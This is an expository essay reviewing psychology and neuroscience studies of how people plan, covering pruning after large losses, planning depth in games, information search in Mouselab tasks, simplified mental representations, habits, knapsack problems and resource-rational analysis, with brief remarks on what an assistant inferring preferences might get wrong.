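People simulate events far more slowly than the assistant, which scores a complete day in a millisecond. In *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues review recordings of brain activity in which people appear to step through possible futures at two speeds. Fast sequences have 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, while slower ones take about 800 milliseconds per state, which is probably closer to the conscious experience of planning. At the slower speed, 12 hourly decisions take almost ten seconds, so a person could go through about six possible days in a minute and would need about 300,000 years to go through all $10^{12}$ possible days.

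Other animals also seem to look ahead. In 1948, the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats could plan routes through a maze they had freely explored. Neuroscientists have since recorded place cells, neurons that are active when an animal is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork, the cells for places along the possible paths ahead become active in sequence, and the routes these sequences represent closely match where the rat goes next. This is good evidence that rats simulate routes, although the match alone doesn't prove that the simulation determined the choice.

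Since nobody can observe planning directly, psychologists usually fit a model to people's choices and infer from it how they planned.

### Dropping plans that start badly

Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012), in *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, tested whether people stop thinking about a sequence of moves when they come to a large loss. Their 46 participants used two buttons to move between six states on a screen. They gained or lost a known amount with each move and tried to find the most profitable sequence of two to eight moves. There are 256 possible sequences of eight moves.

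The largest gain was always 140, and some large losses led to it. The large losses were 140 for one group, 100 for another and 70 for a third. In the first group, the gain only cancelled the loss, and an equally good sequence without a large loss was always available. In the third group, taking the loss and then the gain left a participant 70 ahead, so ignoring everything beyond the loss substantially reduced a participant's total.

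Participants in all three groups tended to ignore what came after a large loss. A model that examined every sequence to the end predicted 77% of their choices, while the best model predicted 91%. The best model had separate probabilities of stopping the search after a large loss and after any other move, and it included an attraction to states that had been rewarding before. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss.

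Participants did not prune significantly less when pruning cost them money, which is why Huys and colleagues consider it a reflex. But each group had only 15 or 16 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Participants could also overcome the reflex in short problems: they accepted a loss of 70 in a three-move problem, but often avoided the same three moves at the end of a five-move problem.

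The participants weighed losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains, but that alone did not explain their choices. The models still had to include pruning rather than assume that people consider the whole sequence.

An assistant that learns preferences from behaviour can mistake a failure to plan past a loss for a strong dislike of the loss. Suppose a sequence of two moves loses 100 and then gains 140. Someone who stops planning at the loss values the sequence at −100. An observer who assumes that this person considered both moves would conclude that the loss feels like −240, because −240 + 140 = −100. An assistant that made this mistake might never schedule a dentist's appointment for someone who would be glad to have gone.

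### How far ahead people look

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger version of tic-tac-toe as its task. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about $1.2 \times 10^{16}$ unfinished positions.

One model of how people play a board game scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a row, and weighting each one. It searches the most promising moves first and drops moves that look bad. It also skips some patterns at random, as a distracted person might. For 40 people who played against each other, the model predicted 40.8% of moves, far more than chance. When 30 observers who knew the game tried to distinguish the model's moves from human ones, they were right only 55.4% of the time.

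In another experiment, 30 people played for five sessions and gained an average of 90 rating points. The researchers attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The participants' weights for the patterns did not improve. Their estimated depth, meaning the length of the best line of play in the model's search tree, rose by about one move. Estimated depth rose similarly among 1,000 users of a mobile app who had each played at least 100 games. Their weights also improved, but they had started out worse.

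The increase in planning depth with experience is more certain than the depth itself. The estimated depth is four to six moves, which is more than participants report. One reason for the gap is that the model often keeps searching after its decision has settled. When the researchers made it stop earlier, the estimates fell but were still higher for experienced players than for beginners.

Deeper planning doesn't always lead to better play. Another 30 participants played with limits of 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better. By the model's estimates, they also overlooked more patterns at the 20-second limit, which cancelled the benefit of planning further ahead.

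The result bears on an old dispute, summarised in *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023), about whether chess expertise comes mostly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. In 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no difference between stronger and weaker ones. But the stronger players were better at reconstructing a position from memory, and a later experiment found that this advantage depended on the position being legal. In other experiments, time pressure or counting backwards impaired experts more than novices, which supports the search explanation. The two explanations are compatible. In a memory test with 38 participants, van Opheusden and colleagues found that experts were better at reconstructing the patterns that the researchers' model relies on. The researchers suggest that recognising patterns faster lets a player evaluate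 more positions in the same time, and so search deeper.

People who are new to a game may hardly use deep search. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of a beginner with an expert model based on the four-in-a-row research. The expert model expands its search tree 636 times per decision and looks about five moves ahead. The paper concludes that people reason about unfamiliar games with a faster and shallower simulation.

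*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found that how far ahead people plan also depends on the puzzle. Participants traced a path on their phones that had to collect every gem on a grid without passing through any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem solved some puzzles but led to a dead end in others, which required planning up to eight gems ahead.

People also seem to plan less when planning is less useful. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* varied three kinds of randomness, which it calls reliability, volatility and controllability. In the best-fitting models, people's choices depended less on exact differences in value as randomness increased. The paper interprets this as a strategy for saving effort. But people could make similar choices if they planned just as hard but made more mistakes, so this measure alone is not strong evidence of a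 strategy.

### Which information people look up

Some experiments make planning partly visible. In the Mouselab-MDP task, a participant sees a map whose locations hide gains and losses. Clicking on a location reveals its value, but the participant must pay a fee or wait a few seconds for each click. The participant can stop clicking at any time and choose a route. Researchers treat each click as one step of planning. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (Consul, Heindrich and colleagues, 2021) also uses this task.

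Because the clicks have known costs, a computer can work out the best policy for choosing them. Psychologists compared this policy with people's clicks in four experiments. In the first, participants chose routes of three moves, and every location was equally likely to hold −10, −5, 5 or 10 points. On average, they scored 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random, and only 0.92 points less than the best possible score with the same number of clicks. Like the optimal policy, they mostly explored whichever route looked best so far.

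The second experiment varied where the extreme values were. When they were at the start of each route, the best strategy was to check the first location on several routes, but when they were at the end, it was better to follow one route all the way. Each condition had about 90 to 110 participants, and their clicks shifted in the direction that the optimal policy predicted. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and many worked backwards from the end of the routes when the largest values were there.

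People also departed from the optimal policy. When early and late locations were equally informative, they still preferred to work forwards. They clicked on a location next to one they had already revealed, or next to the start, 92.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. They also paid too little attention to how much better the best route was than the second best when deciding whether to stop.

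However, clicking to reveal values differs from planning mentally. The values stay on the screen, so participants don't have to remember them, and waiting three seconds for a number may affect people differently from three seconds of mental effort.

Consul and colleagues used a computer to find good strategies for larger versions of the task, where people had to plan up to eight steps ahead. In these strategies, a person first chooses a destination by its value and then plans a path to it. Teaching people these strategies significantly improved their performance, so the ones they had used on their own were not the best they could carry out.

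### Planning with a simplified picture

A person planning a trip to the gym probably doesn't consider what is in the fridge. Ignoring irrelevant facts can save a lot of computation. If 33 yes-or-no facts describe the person's situation and only ten of them matter for the plan, leaving out the rest reduces the number of possible states from 8.6 billion to 1,024.

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (2021) tested with mazes whether people keep an obstacle in mind if doing so improves their plan enough to justify the added complexity. People may instead notice whatever is close to their route, so the study used mazes in which some obstacles were critical to the plan regardless of their distance from the best path.

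After navigating a maze, participants had to recall the obstacles and rate their confidence. The theory predicted their answers even when the researchers accounted for ten alternatives, including visual features and other models of search. Removing the theory's prediction from the statistical model worsened the fit more than removing any of the alternatives.

Participants might also have remembered obstacles because they had seen them or walked around them. To check this, the researchers showed 88 other people patterns that looked exactly like the mazes, and had another 80 follow a marked path without planning it. What these people remembered did not fully explain what the planners remembered.

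The experiment supports the claim that people plan with a simplified picture, but not the claim that they find the best one by comparing all the possibilities. If a person can keep or ignore each of 33 facts, there are 8.6 billion possible simplifications. Choosing among these could take more effort than planning with all the details, so people must have a quicker way to choose one.

People also simplify planning by dividing a task into subgoals. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* argues that people choose subgoals partly because they make planning easier. Its example is cooking dinner, which someone might split into choosing a recipe, buying the ingredients and preparing the food. Subgoals also make it easier to reuse earlier solutions. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* suggests that someone who often walks from the bed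 to the bedroom door could store this sequence and use it in many longer plans. The paper proposes this as an extension of its model and did not test it.

### Habits and stored predictions

The best-known experiment on habits is the two-step task. A participant chooses between two symbols, and the choice makes one of two other pairs of symbols more likely to appear. Choosing from that second pair may win money. Suppose the left symbol leads to pair A 70% of the time and to pair B otherwise, while the right symbol usually leads to B. A participant picks left, gets pair B, and wins.

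A habit makes the person more likely to pick left again, because left was followed by a reward. Someone who plans with a model of the task is more likely to switch to right, because right is the better way to reach B. In the original experiment, published in 2011, people's choices looked like a mixture of habit and planning.

Kuperwajs and colleagues note that a more sophisticated kind of habit learning can produce choices that look planned, and that people who plan with wrong assumptions about the task can look as if they are following habits. The two-step task is therefore weak evidence that people have two separate systems.

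Experiments that change one part of a task after people have learned it can distinguish between more kinds of storage:

| What the person uses | If rewards change | If transitions change |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values of actions | Keeps the old choice at first | Keeps the old choice at first |
| Stored predictions of later states | Adjusts | Keeps the old choice at first |
| A world model and a new search | Adjusts | Adjusts |

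The predictions in the second row are the successor representation. In 2017, Ida Momennejad and co-authors tested both situations and found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. One would expect this if people store predictions of later states, perhaps combined with some new planning. Stored action values alone would not produce this difference.

People do some of their planning before they have to choose. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite experiments in which participants also planned when they received a reward or while they rested between rounds. An assistant that updates its stored values overnight similarly does some of its work before it has to choose.

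People may also combine searching with habits in a single decision. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* proposes a model that searches only where more thought is likely to help and uses stored values beyond that point. The model reproduces several results from the experiment by Huys and colleagues, including the effect of time pressure on depth. But those results were already known, so this is weaker support than a successful prediction about a new task.

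### Problems that are hard for computers

The knapsack problem is to choose the items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit, and it is NP-hard. Someone choosing which errands to do in four free hours faces the same problem, with time in place of weight. Suppose one errand takes three hours and is worth 9 points, and two others take two hours each and are worth 5 points each. The first errand gives the most points per hour, but it leaves no time for either of the others, which together are worth 10 points.

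Carsten Murawski and Peter Bossaerts reported in 2016 that people did worse on knapsack problems that are harder for computers. Only a minority found the best solution, and they often found it quickly but appeared not to realise it was the best. This makes sense, because checking that no better selection exists is much harder than checking that a selection fits. Participants also kept working well past the point where more effort was worthwhile.

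In 2022, Juan Pablo Franco and co-authors extended this research to three tasks, including the knapsack problem. Measures of how hard each problem was for a computer predicted both how long people took and how often they were right. These measures apply to individual problems, unlike NP-hardness, which only describes how difficulty grows with problem size in the worst case. The same problems can be hard for people and computers even if they use different algorithms.

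### Do people make the best use of limited thought?

Many of these researchers interpret their results through resource-rational analysis, which assumes that people use their limited mental resources as well as possible. Consul and colleagues score a planning strategy $h$ in an environment $e$ by

$$RR(h,e) = \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{total}} \mid h,e] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[N \mid h,e],$$

where $R_{\text{total}}$ is the reward from the resulting plan, $N$ is the number of planning steps and $\lambda$ is the cost of each step. A resource-rational strategy has the highest possible score.

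Critics object that a researcher can choose $\lambda$ after seeing what people did, and so make almost any choice of when to stop searching look rational. Suppose each randomly drawn day is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points. Stopping at the first day worth at least 70 is optimal if the effort of considering another day is equivalent to losing 4.5 points. Stopping at the first day worth at least 80 is optimal if that effort is equivalent to losing 2 points.

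The theory becomes testable if the cost stays fixed while the problem changes. If days can be worth up to 200 points and considering one still costs 4.5 points, the person who stopped at 70 should stop at about 158. Someone who accepts any day worth at least 70% of the maximum would stop at 140. An experiment could therefore distinguish these two people, even though they behaved identically in the first problem.

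The Mouselab experiments come close to such a test. The researchers fitted the cost to each participant's clicks, but they based their predictions of how search order would change on where they had put the extreme values, and people's clicks changed as predicted. The maze experiment is also fairly strong evidence, because its main prediction had no parameters fitted to people's answers.

*Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* tested the theory outside the laboratory. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much deeper search would improve the choice of move in positions from more than 12 million online games. Players thought longer in positions where deeper search helped more, and the effect was greater for stronger players. Because the estimates of benefit came from Stockfish, the researchers did not have to infer them from the players'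 thinking times. But the result does not show that players spend the right amount of time thinking.

Other results fit less well. People in the pruning experiment ignored what came after a large loss about as often when this led to a worse outcome as when it didn't. In the knapsack experiment, people put in more effort than was worthwhile. Consul and colleagues improved people's planning by teaching them, although people who don't know a better strategy could still be making good use of the ones they know.

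Extra mental effort could explain some of these departures. In Mouselab, for example, people may prefer to work forwards because jumping between distant locations is harder. Adding a preference for working forwards improved the model's predictions, including in a fourth experiment in which participants looked up hotel prices to plan a road trip. They looked up a city out of order only 7.2% of the time, and were more likely to do so when the information was more valuable. This supports a trade-off between effort and benefit, but the researchers added the preference because people had departed from the original model. To test whether the preference reflects real mental effort, they would have to measure that effort in one task and use it to predict behaviour in another.
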